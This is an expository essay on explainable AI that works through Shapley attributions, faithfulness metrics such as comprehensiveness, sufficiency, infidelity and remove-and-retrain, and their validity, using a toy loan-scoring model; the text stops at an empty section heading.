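# Which properties of AI explanations can be defined and tested today

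## Explanations, their desired properties, and what makes a property testable

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to show why a model produced its output. Many models in use today, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from those numbers. People who refuse loans, diagnose patients or certify products with these models still owe others a reason. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations. They have also listed many qualities a good explanation should have, such as being faithful to the model, stable, short, understandable and useful for catching discrimination. Some of these qualities have exact definitions and tests, while others are little more than words of praise, and you can rarely tell which from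 the name alone.

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model f, and usually one input x, and returns a statement about why f gave its output for x. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes the result as E(f, x), or just E(f) when the method explains the whole model at once. This notation leaves out the reader, whereas *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. The choice of definition matters for testing because a computer can repeatedly check any property that depends only on f, x and E(f, x), but testing a property that depends on the audience requires finding people from that audience.

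### Kinds of explanation, on one loan application

Take a bank with a very small, invented loan model. It looks at three yes/no features, each worth 1 or 0: A is a steady income, B is savings, and C is a home in a postcode the bank favours. The score is

s = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.2AB + 0.1C

and the bank approves anyone who reaches 0.5. The term 0.2AB is an interaction, since it adds to the score only when the applicant has both income and savings. An applicant with all three features, written (1,1,1), scores 0.9 and gets the loan. Many explanation methods also need a baseline, meaning the reference values that stand in for a feature when the method "removes" it. Here the baseline is (0,0,0), which scores 0.2. Nobody would need an explanation method for a formula this short. Its use is that one can hold every explanation up against the truth.

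A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. There are several ways to get the numbers:

- LIME makes many variations of the input, records what the model does with them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the attributions.
- Shapley values divide the score among the features by a rule from game theory.
- Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the score moves when the feature moves a little.

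A rationale is a subset of the input given as the reason, without any numbers. "Steady income" would work as a rationale for our applicant, because income alone, with everything else at the baseline, already brings the score to 0.5.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without a steady income, the applicant would have scored 0.4 and the bank would have refused. No other single change would have led to a refusal, since the score would have been 0.6 without the savings and 0.8 without the postcode.

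*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, also lists explanations that use concepts, typical examples, a simpler stand-in model or natural language. Some kinds of explanation have a more clearly defined goal than others. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) praises counterfactuals for having a definite objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. It criticises LIME for making the user choose how wide a neighbourhood to draw variations from without making explicit what aspect of the explanation this choice controls.

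### Deriving the Shapley attribution

The Shapley value began as a way for a group of players to share a joint cost fairly. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, spell out the translation: the model takes the place of the cost function and the features take the place of the players. The rule needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the features. In the version they call Baseline Shapley, the features in S keep the applicant's values and all the others drop to the baseline. For the loan model that gives eight numbers:

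- nothing present: 0.2
- A alone: 0.5; B alone: 0.3; C alone: 0.3
- A and B: 0.8; A and C: 0.6; B and C: 0.4
- all three: 0.9

We can add the features one at a time and credit each with the resulting rise in the score. The credit depends on the order. Savings add 0.1 if they enter first but 0.3 if they enter after income, because the interaction then takes effect. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each feature's credit over all six possible orders of the three features.

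| Order of entry | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The usual formula does the same averaging without listing the orders. With n features, the value of feature i is the sum, over every subset S that lacks i, of

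|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A the four subsets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A's value is therefore 0.3/3 + 0.5/6 + 0.3/6 + 0.5/3 = 0.4.

So the attribution is (0.4, 0.2, 0.1). It adds up to 0.7, the difference between the baseline's 0.2 and the applicant's 0.9. The values for A and B each combine that feature's own term with half of the 0.2 that A and B contribute only together.

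Sundararajan and Najmi list this adding-up as the efficiency axiom, alongside others such as dummy (a feature the model never uses gets zero) and symmetry (two features that play the same role in the model, with the same values in the input and in the baseline, get the same credit). People often justify Shapley values with a theorem showing that no other rule satisfies a certain set of such axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi think the theorem justifies them much less than it seems to, because it applies only after someone has chosen v, and there are many ways to choose it. One popular choice handles missing features by averaging the model's output over people in the data who share the applicant's known values. In a small example of theirs, the model computes y² and doesn't use x, but x and y tend to be high together in the data, so x gets half of the total credit of 22.5. The same thing happened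 on a real diabetes dataset, where seven of the ten features played no part in a linear model but still received non-zero attributions. Someone auditing a lender with this choice of v could wrongly conclude that the model uses an applicant's sex.

The baseline matters just as much. If the bank compares our applicant with someone who has a steady income and nothing else, (1,0,0), instead of with (0,0,0), the attribution becomes (0, 0.3, 0.1), and steady income gets no credit. Both attributions are correct, but the original explains why the score is 0.9 rather than 0.2, and the new one explains why it is 0.9 rather than 0.5. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns about all-zeros baselines because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In the loan model, however, zero means that the applicant lacks the feature.

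Gradients give another answer. If we let A, B and C vary continuously, the derivatives at (1,1,1) are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9 and so do not account for the 0.7. Integrated Gradients, the variant that Sundararajan and Najmi compare with Baseline Shapley, averages the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant and multiplies each average by the change in that feature. On that line, the derivative for A rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and averages 0.4, the one for B averages 0.2, and the one for C stays at 0.1. The results match the Shapley values only because the loan formula is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. The two methods can disagree on models without this property.

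### The claim that four properties are ready

Even a five-term formula allows at least three defensible attributions for one applicant, which raises the question of what makes an attribution good. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, preprint, May 2026) collects about fifty desired properties of explanations from the literature, from faithfulness and privacy to trust and legal compliance. Its main criticism is that researchers treat these properties as equal goals, when some of them presuppose others. For example, accountability presupposes faithfulness, because an auditor cannot hold a bank to account with explanations that misdescribe its model.

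They therefore sort each property by what it constrains, which they call its target. Fairness and safety constrain the AI system, so only a change to the model can bring them about. Faithfulness and scalability belong to the explanation method. Accessibility and complexity belong to the individual explanation as a piece of communication. Trust and satisfaction are states of the people who use it, and accountability and legal compliance depend on institutions. They also classify properties by purpose and by how one would justify them, but the target matters most for testing. Sorting by target helps prevent the mistake of trying to fix a model by improving its explanations. If the postcode term in the loan model disadvantages some group, better explanations will not change any applicant's score.

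Zhang, Wang and Hermanns ask four questions to judge how far research on a property has progressed. The first is whether anyone has analysed the property well enough to define it clearly. They call this epistemic accessibility, which is unrelated to the accessibility of explanations. The other three are whether anyone has expressed the property formally, for instance as a formula, whether algorithms exist that achieve it, and whether there are clear metrics to determine if, or to what degree, something has it.

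The paper calls a property operationalisable if it passes on all four counts, meaning that it can be implemented and measured now, given enough concrete detail. A mechanism-dependent property first needs a new mechanism, perhaps in the model, the explanation method or an institution's procedures. Downstream properties are high-level goals that cannot be achieved until the mechanisms they depend on exist. Explanations may help achieve them but are not enough on their own. The paper adds that a low rating does not make a property invalid.

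They make this claim in one of their two worked cases, a legal audit that an AI system must pass before it may enter the market. There they write that properties "such as" faithfulness, accessibility, robustness and detecting bias are both formalisable and evaluable. The claim covers only two of the four criteria and leaves open whether any algorithm reliably produces explanations with these properties. In the other worked case, for example, they describe a preference for recent causes, which they call chronology, as having formulas and evaluation methods but hardly any algorithms.

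The support for the claim is also thin in places, and the sentence that states it has no references. In the other case, which concerns human oversight, the paper does name tests for faithfulness (perturb the input, or check against counterfactuals) and for robustness (test under a shift in the data). But the work it cites for robustness is a benchmark of how well a neural network's predictions survive corrupted inputs, which measures the robustness of the model, not of its explanations. For bias, the paper points to earlier research that relates explanation techniques to formal notions of fairness. For accessibility, a word its sources use in several senses, it names no test. The paper acknowledges that its framework rests on interpretation and judgment, allows other valid decompositions, and lacks large-scale empirical validation. It seems fair to treat the claim as an informed hypothesis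 about four quite different properties, and it may well hold for some of them but not others.

Other surveys disagree about one of the four. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, classify bias detection as part of the quality of the model, along with accuracy and privacy. Dembinsky and colleagues leave fairness out of their framework because, they argue, it concerns the model's behavior even when people measure it with explanations. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns can answer that they mean whether explanations help to identify a bias, which is a question about the explanations. But this depends on what someone achieves with the explanations, so a formula for the explanation alone would not be enough. A test would need a biased model and a criterion for having found the bias.

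### Which properties have metrics

In the fullest count of existing metrics, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They merged the metrics into 41 groups that work in similar ways and assigned the groups to seven desiderata. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness, has the most, with 18 groups aimed at it directly and 3 in part. Plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect, has 12. Coverage (whether every input gets an explanation) and consistency (whether the method gives the same explanation when rerun on the same input) have 2 each, and efficiency has 1. Parsimony, or brevity, and continuity, which is close to what others call robustness, fall in between.

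The literature is also uneven within these groups. Comparing explanations with a dataset where the right answer is supposedly known has 119 references, and removing features in order of their alleged importance has 75, while the median group has 5 and eight groups have only one. The review leaves out user studies because it covers only metrics that run without human participants.

A high number of metrics is not necessarily a good sign. Efficiency needs few because it can be measured by timing, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that one well-aligned metric can serve a property better than many weak proxies. They take the variety of fidelity metrics as a sign that there is no universally accepted way to measure fidelity. Of the four properties in the claim, their review gives solid evidence of activity on faithfulness and robustness, but almost none on accessibility, which is not among the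 seven desiderata, or fairness, which they set aside. Subhash and colleagues looked for properties with mathematical formulas and found four main groups: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). These again include robustness and faithfulness, here called fidelity, but not accessibility.

What it means to call a property "evaluable" depends on the kind of evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish three kinds: a proof that a method always has some property, an automatic score on real models and data, and an experiment with people who have a task to do. The loan model illustrates all three. It is provable for every model that Baseline Shapley values add up to the difference in score, so an experiment could add nothing. The drop in score when the features with the largest attributions are removed has to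 be computed case by case. Finding out whether a loan officer makes fewer mistakes when she sees the attribution requires a study, because neither the proof nor the computed score predicts the result.

Löfström and colleagues searched the existing surveys for threshold values that would mark an explanation as acceptable, and found none for any criterion. Three years later, Dembinsky and colleagues report that few metrics have clear thresholds. Most tests can therefore be used to rank two methods but not to certify either. This may be enough for a researcher comparing methods, but it is a problem for the legal audit in which Zhang, Wang and Hermanns make their claim, because an audit for market approval must end in a yes or a no.

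Researchers also test explanations much more often than they define what the tests are for. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% formally defined the explanation's objective, while 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness. At least 45% of the papers therefore reported a faithfulness test without formally defining the explanation's objective. These percentages are approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the model's errors.

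*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) distinguishes a property, which is a concept, from a metric, which makes the concept measurable, and argues that turning a property into a metric is neither unique nor exact. Several metrics can target the same property but support different conclusions about the same explanation. This problem is most serious for faithfulness. A method can pass some faithfulness tests and fail others, and Moshkovitz and colleagues trace long-running disputes in the field to these mixed results.

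## Faithfulness: what the main formulas compute

Faithfulness is easiest to test when the explanation is itself a model. If someone explains a neural network by fitting a small decision tree to its outputs, we can run both on the same inputs and count how often they disagree. Rationales and attributions don't make predictions of their own, as Subhash and colleagues note, so researchers instead remove some input features, run the model again, and check whether its score changes as the explanation implies it should. The main formulas differ in which features are removed, what replaces them, and what change in score counts as correct. All of them risk giving the model inputs unlike its training data.

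### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages supporting each answer, proposed two scores for rationales. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicted on the full input x, and let R be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

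High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence drops when the supposed reasons for its prediction are removed. Confusingly, low sufficiency is also good, because the rationale alone then nearly preserves the original score.

DeYoung and colleagues delete words from a text. In the loan model we can reset features to the baseline of 0. Take the rationale {A}, steady income. Removing income lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. Keeping only income gives a score of 0.5, so sufficiency is 0.4. The same arithmetic covers every possible rationale for this applicant:

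| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} income | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| {B} savings | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {C} postcode | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| {A, C} | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {B, C} | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.7 | 0 |

A rationale that includes every word has the best value in both columns, so comparisons only make sense between rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues turn an attribution into a rationale by taking as many of its top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset. Alternatively, they compute the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

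The table also shows that comprehensiveness is hard to describe in words. DeYoung and colleagues describe it as checking whether the rationale includes all the features the prediction needed. But {A, C} scores as high as {A, B} even though it leaves out savings, because savings affect the prediction no more than the postcode does when income is missing. Subhash and colleagues read a high value as a sign that the explanation contains few unimportant features. Yet {A} would keep its comprehensiveness of 0.5 if we added a feature the model never uses. Their reading works only when explanations have a fixed length, because an unimportant feature then takes the place of an important one.

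*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses the same two names for measures based on whether the predicted class changes. Its comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the rationale changes the class, and its sufficiency is 1 if the rationale alone preserves it, so higher is better for both. "Steady income" is a perfect rationale under this version because the bank refuses without it and approves with it alone. The original sufficiency still penalizes it by 0.4 for the part of the score it leaves out. Anyone comparing published sufficiency results needs to check which version each paper used.

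In the *ERASER* experiments, the two original scores often agreed. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each text using LIME, gradients and attention (the weights a neural network computes for words as it reads them). LIME beat the other two on both scores in six of the seven datasets. Gradients and attention are harder to separate because, in five datasets, gradients were better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The gaps in sufficiency were only 0.009 to 0.015, so I would not read much into any single one. On one question-answering dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, meaning that the model was more confident on the selected words than on the full text. The formula scores this as better than 0, but such a rationale is not obviously more faithful than one that exactly reproduces the model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open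 question.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

An attribution gives numbers, so a test can also check whether the numbers are right. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution φ as a forecast. If I is the change subtracted from the input, the forecast is that the score will fall by I·φ, the sum of the attributions after multiplying each by the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast, over changes drawn from some chosen distribution:

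infidelity(φ) = average over I of ( I·φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the forecast was perfect. In the loan model, every feature we remove goes from 1 to 0, so I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

A one-at-a-time attribution gives each feature the drop in score when we remove that feature alone. Here it is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), while the Shapley attribution is (0.4, 0.2, 0.1). If the test removes single features, the one-at-a-time attribution has zero infidelity by construction. The Shapley values are off by 0.1 for both income and savings, so their infidelity is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0)/3, or about 0.0067. If the test removes all three features together, the score falls by 0.7, which equals the sum of the Shapley values. The one-at-a-time values add up to 0.9, because the values for income and savings each include the full 0.2 interaction,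 and their infidelity is 0.2² = 0.04.

| Features the test removes | Infidelity of Shapley | Infidelity of one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|
| one, at random | 0.0067 | 0 |
| two, at random | 0.0067 | 0.0133 |
| all three | 0 | 0.04 |

So the ranking reverses even though the model, applicant and formula stay the same. If the test is equally likely to remove one feature or two, the two attributions tie.

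Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Removing single features makes the one-at-a-time attribution optimal, and changing single features by tiny amounts makes the gradient optimal. Removing groups of all sizes, with a certain weighting, makes the Shapley value optimal. Removing all features at once makes any attribution optimal if it adds up to the whole difference. This last test is very weak, because (0, 0, 0.7), which credits the entire difference to the applicant's postcode, would also get a perfect score of 0. The distribution of changes therefore largely determines which attribution scores best. The subject matter sometimes helps with choosing this distribution. For images, Yeh and colleagues argue for removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information when their neighbours remain.

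Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. They fix the number of features to remove, reset many groups of that size to the baseline, and correlate the sum of each group's attributions with the resulting drop in the score. A higher correlation is better, and the maximum is 1. On the loan model, removing one feature at a time gives 0.98 for the Shapley values and 1 for the one-at-a-time values. Removing two at a time gives 0.94 for the Shapley values and 0.87 for the one-at-a-time values, so the ranking reverses here too.

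A correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten would not change it. Adding the same constant to each attribution would not change it either, because all the groups have the same size. This suits a user who only wants to know which features matter more, but the score doesn't show whether the attribution values themselves are right. The number of groups can also make the score impractical to compute exactly. There are about 155 million ways to pick 15 features out of 30, so Bhatt and colleagues sample the groups, and they warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

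### Deletion, insertion and prediction gaps

Other tests use only an attribution's ranking of the features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) restates several of them in a common notation.

For a deletion curve, the tester removes features from most to least important, according to the explanation, and plots the model's score after each step. A small area under the curve is good because it means the score fell sharply early on. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) resembles the deletion measure, but it averages the drops in the score across the steps, so a high value is good.

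For our applicant, deleting income, savings and postcode in that order gives scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and an area of 0.42 on a horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. Inserting them in the same order gives scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and an area of 0.62. The Shapley and one-at-a-time attributions both rank the features in this order, so neither curve distinguishes them. An attribution that ranked postcode above savings would get the same deletion area but a smaller insertion area, 0.55.

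PGI and PGU are the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features. To compute PGI, the tester adds random noise to the k top-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the predicted probability. A high value is good. PGU is computed the same way, but with noise on all the other features, so a low value is good. The reported figure is usually the area under the curve over several values of k. Random noise makes little sense for yes/no features, but if we reset them instead and take k = 1, PGI is 0.5 and PGU is 0.4. These match the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of {A}, because resetting everything outside a rationale amounts to keeping only the rationale.

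The absolute value in PGI matters when a feature counts against the outcome. Suppose the bank also knew of an old default that lowered our approved applicant's score by 0.1. Resetting it would raise the score, so a rationale naming only the default would have a comprehensiveness of −0.1 but a PGI of 0.1. Comprehensiveness is positive only when the named features supported the decision, whereas PGI doesn't depend on the direction of the change. Subhash and colleagues obscure this difference by writing comprehensiveness with an absolute value, which the original formula doesn't have.

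### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight of these criteria have the same three parts, which together they call the faithfulness functional:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester sets beside x, and how often each one occurs.
- The assessment rule states what counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison.
- The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually by taking the mean.

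The three parts count as a reconstruction only if they rank all explanations of the same output exactly as the original formula does. The eight criteria fall into three families. Correspondence criteria require that attributions predict or track changes in the score. Dependence criteria require that disturbing the features named in the explanation changes the score. Retained support and invariance criteria require that the named features keep the score high on their own, or that disturbing the other features leaves it unchanged.

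| Family | Criterion | Altered inputs | What counts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | any chosen distribution of changes | small squared error of the forecast |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | random groups of one size reset | attribution sums that rise and fall with the drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | large drop |
| Dependence | AOPC | top features disturbed, step by step | large drop |
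| Dependence | PGI | noise on top features | large change either way |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | rationale alone | small drop |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | top features restored, step by step | high score |
| Retained support and invariance | PGU | noise on the other features | small change either way |

All of them aggregate by the mean except faithfulness correlation.

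Shanklin and colleagues also define when two criteria conflict. Criteria F and F′ are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there are two explanations e and e′ of the same output such that e is more faithful under F and e′ is more faithful under F′. Ties don't count. One case is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often the criteria conflict. The loan model shows that infidelity with single removals and infidelity with joint removal are rank-non-equivalent.

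On the loan model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency never rank two rationales in opposite orders, although each has ties that the other breaks. Shanklin and colleagues therefore construct a model with four yes/no features and a score of 20 when all are present. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each as its rationale. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature and has an infidelity of 0, but keeping only its top two features lowers the score from 20 to 1. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best sufficiency, and (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness. The three measures favor different attributions even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

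### One requirement or several?

There are three ways to understand such conflicts. Researchers may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people hold rival concepts of fairness. They may share a concept that is too general to determine a formula, so each formula adds different details. Or they may be measuring the same quantity using methods with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second account fits best because faithfulness is a single requirement that is incompletely specified. They add that the three accounts are not mutually exclusive.

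I think their best argument does not need the functional. We can't judge whether an explanation is accurate until we know what it means, and most explanations are ambiguous. "Steady income" could mean that the applicant needed her income to get the loan, or that her income was enough. An attribution could be a forecast of what happens if she loses one thing, in which case the one-at-a-time values are correct, or a division of the whole difference between her and the baseline, in which case the Shapley values are correct. Once we settle which of these the bank means, no disagreement about this applicant remains.

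The argument from the reconstructions is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues observe that all eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's scores at x and at the comparison inputs, and they take this as evidence of a shared standard of accuracy. But they count a criterion as an instance of the functional only if those scores are all it uses from the model. They mention a rival concept, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation actually uses the stated reasons. A test based on that concept could not have entered their table, so the eight criteria share a standard partly because of how they were selected.

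They also reject the idea that the formulas are different instruments for measuring one quantity, arguing that each reconstruction recovers its formula exactly and that the formulas define different quantities. This shows that the formulas are not noisy versions of each other, but not that their designers meant them as definitions. DeYoung and colleagues offered comprehensiveness and sufficiency as simple first metrics for something they did not yet know how to measure, so the two metrics sound more like proxies than definitions.

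I think the conclusion holds within the scope Shanklin and colleagues set, which covers attributions and rationales for single outputs of a fixed prediction model and excludes tests that change the model, such as retraining it after removing features. Looking for the one correct formula is a mistake there, and whoever reports a score should state which claim it tests and why that claim suits the use. Shanklin and colleagues try this out on the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse.

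### Sufficiency on real inputs

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid removal altogether by looking at other inputs from the population on which the model will be used. They define two probabilities, both of which should be high:

- Consistency is the probability that a random input with the same explanation as x also gets the same prediction.
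- Sufficiency is the probability that a random input to which x's explanation applies gets the same prediction, whatever explanation that input itself received.

Suppose a method gives the reason "savings" to every approved applicant who has savings, and to nobody else. Its consistency for that reason is 1, because everyone who received it got the loan. But sufficiency also counts people with savings and no income, whom the bank refuses. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, half of those with savings are approved, so sufficiency is 0.5. If 90% of savers have a steady income, sufficiency rises to 0.9 without any change to the model or the explanation.

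This dependence on the population is deliberate. Dasgupta and colleagues compared four explanation methods on two groups from a census dataset with different shares of high earners. The rule-based method Anchors was the most consistent in one group, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, was the most consistent in the other. They advise against using an explanation method on people for whom nobody has checked it.

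The main difficulty is that the tester has to see the same explanation more than once. When Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as their own explanations, the true scores were 1, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9. They also prove that if every input gets a unique explanation, a method with perfect scores and a method with scores of 0.5 can look identical on every finite sample.

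Attributions have this problem because two people rarely get exactly the same numbers. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, since its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a constant, and so reveal the output. Yet its estimated consistency on the census data was 0.02. After they grouped similar attributions, the estimate ranged from 0.11 to 0.95, depending on the grouping. The proof also doesn't show that SHAP credits the right features, because an attribution that always credited the whole difference to the postcode would reveal the output just as well.

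### Sufficiency by proof

A sample can't rule out exceptions. If a thousand random applicants with a steady income all get the loan, we can be 95% confident that the bank refuses fewer than about 0.3% of such applicants, but not that it refuses none. Logic-based explanation methods try to rule out exceptions by finding a sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. They usually also require the set to be minimal, so that dropping any value from it would break the guarantee.

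"Steady income" is a sufficient reason in the loan model. The four kinds of applicant with an income score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so the bank approves all of them. "Savings" is not a sufficient reason, because someone with savings and nothing else scores 0.3. It would still not be one if every saver in the bank's records had an income, although its sufficiency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it would then be 1. A proof also covers people who may never apply, which helps an auditor who worries about unusual cases but can make reasons longer than ordinary use requires.

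Such proofs can require a lot of computation. Four combinations are easy to check, but 30 yes/no features left open produce more than a billion. The model's structure can reduce the work. In the loan model, every term is positive, so it is enough to check the worst case, an applicant with an income and nothing else. Neural networks generally have no such shortcut, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The prover also needs the model's formula or weights, whereas the sampling tests need only its outputs.

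A decision can also have more than one provably correct explanation. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.6, income alone would no longer be enough, and our applicant would have two minimal sufficient reasons: income with savings, and income with the favoured postcode. Both are provably correct, though only the second mentions the postcode.

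## Whether faithfulness scores measure faithfulness

For the loan model, anyone can check a faithfulness score against the bank's own formula. Nobody can do this for a deep neural network, so a score that is easy to compute may measure something other than faithfulness. Psychologists who design tests call a test valid if it measures what they intend it to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied this distinction to tests of saliency maps, which are attributions that give every pixel of an image a number. A valid test must be reliable, but a reliable test can still be invalid, as bathroom scales would be if someone used them to measure height.

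A direct check of validity would compare the score with the true reasons for the model's output. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and people ask for explanations because they don't know it. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect evidence, much of which comes from testing how well a metric scores explanations that cannot be right.

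### Inputs the model has never seen

Most faithfulness tests require removing features from the input. This is harmless in the loan model, since an applicant without savings is still an ordinary applicant. But a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may misclassify it because it looks strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

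Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs damaged in the same way, and these copies reached 63.53%. Retraining removed more than four fifths of the drop, so a random tenth of the pixels holds enough information for most of the correct answers.

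In these experiments, the artefact affected some explanations more than others, so it changed their ranking. Without retraining, three common gradient methods seemed good at finding important pixels, but with retraining they did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often worse.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned the retraining step into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels (say 30% of them) with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. The benchmark takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 methods on three datasets, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training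 runs.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network) all did worse than random removal at every level tested. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of several noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad far outperformed random removal. One squares the attributions before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

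Retraining removes one problem, but the score now comes from a different model. Suppose the bank's files recorded income twice, as "salary" and as "wages", and the model used only salary. A faithful explanation would name salary. But if we delete salary from every file and retrain, the new model can learn to use wages and make the same decisions as before, so ROAR gives the explanation no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. To address duplicates, they remove different fractions of the features and look for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy disappears. This can reveal that duplicates exist, but not which copy the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines for image attributions, concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains a particular model.

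*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; current version presented at a 2026 workshop) shows a less obvious weakness. Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it usually improved the ROAR score. Across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, one type of blur lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. The results were similar on ROAD, a later benchmark designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the label, at 78 and 76 of 81.

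The cause seems to be the shape of what is removed. When Song and colleagues removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed half of each photograph as one randomly placed rectangle, accuracy fell to 28%. Networks can fill in scattered holes from neighbouring pixels more easily than one large hole. Neither kind of removal uses any information about the model, but the rectangle would score much better as an explanation under ROAR. This casts some doubt on the two methods that scored best in the original benchmark, since Hooker and colleagues remarked that these methods appeared to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

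Song and colleagues construct a case that rules out defending ROAR on the grounds that blurring removes noise from a map and so makes it a better explanation. Each input has two independent yes/no features, and the label is a copy of the first. The attribution ranks one feature or the other on top, depending on the model, so removing the top feature destroys the information about the label only half the time. Replacing this attribution with one that always ranks the first feature on top gives the best possible ROAR score, because the first feature predicts the label, but the new attribution carries no information about the model.

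*F-Fidelity* (Zheng et al., 2025) is designed to avoid both the strange inputs and the need for a separate model for each explanation method. It fine-tunes the model once on inputs with randomly masked features, without using any explanation, and then tests every method on that same fine-tuned model, removing features in a way that keeps the inputs similar to the masked ones. Because the tested model is a fine-tuned copy, the results apply to the original only if fine-tuning has not changed which features the model uses.

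### Randomising the model

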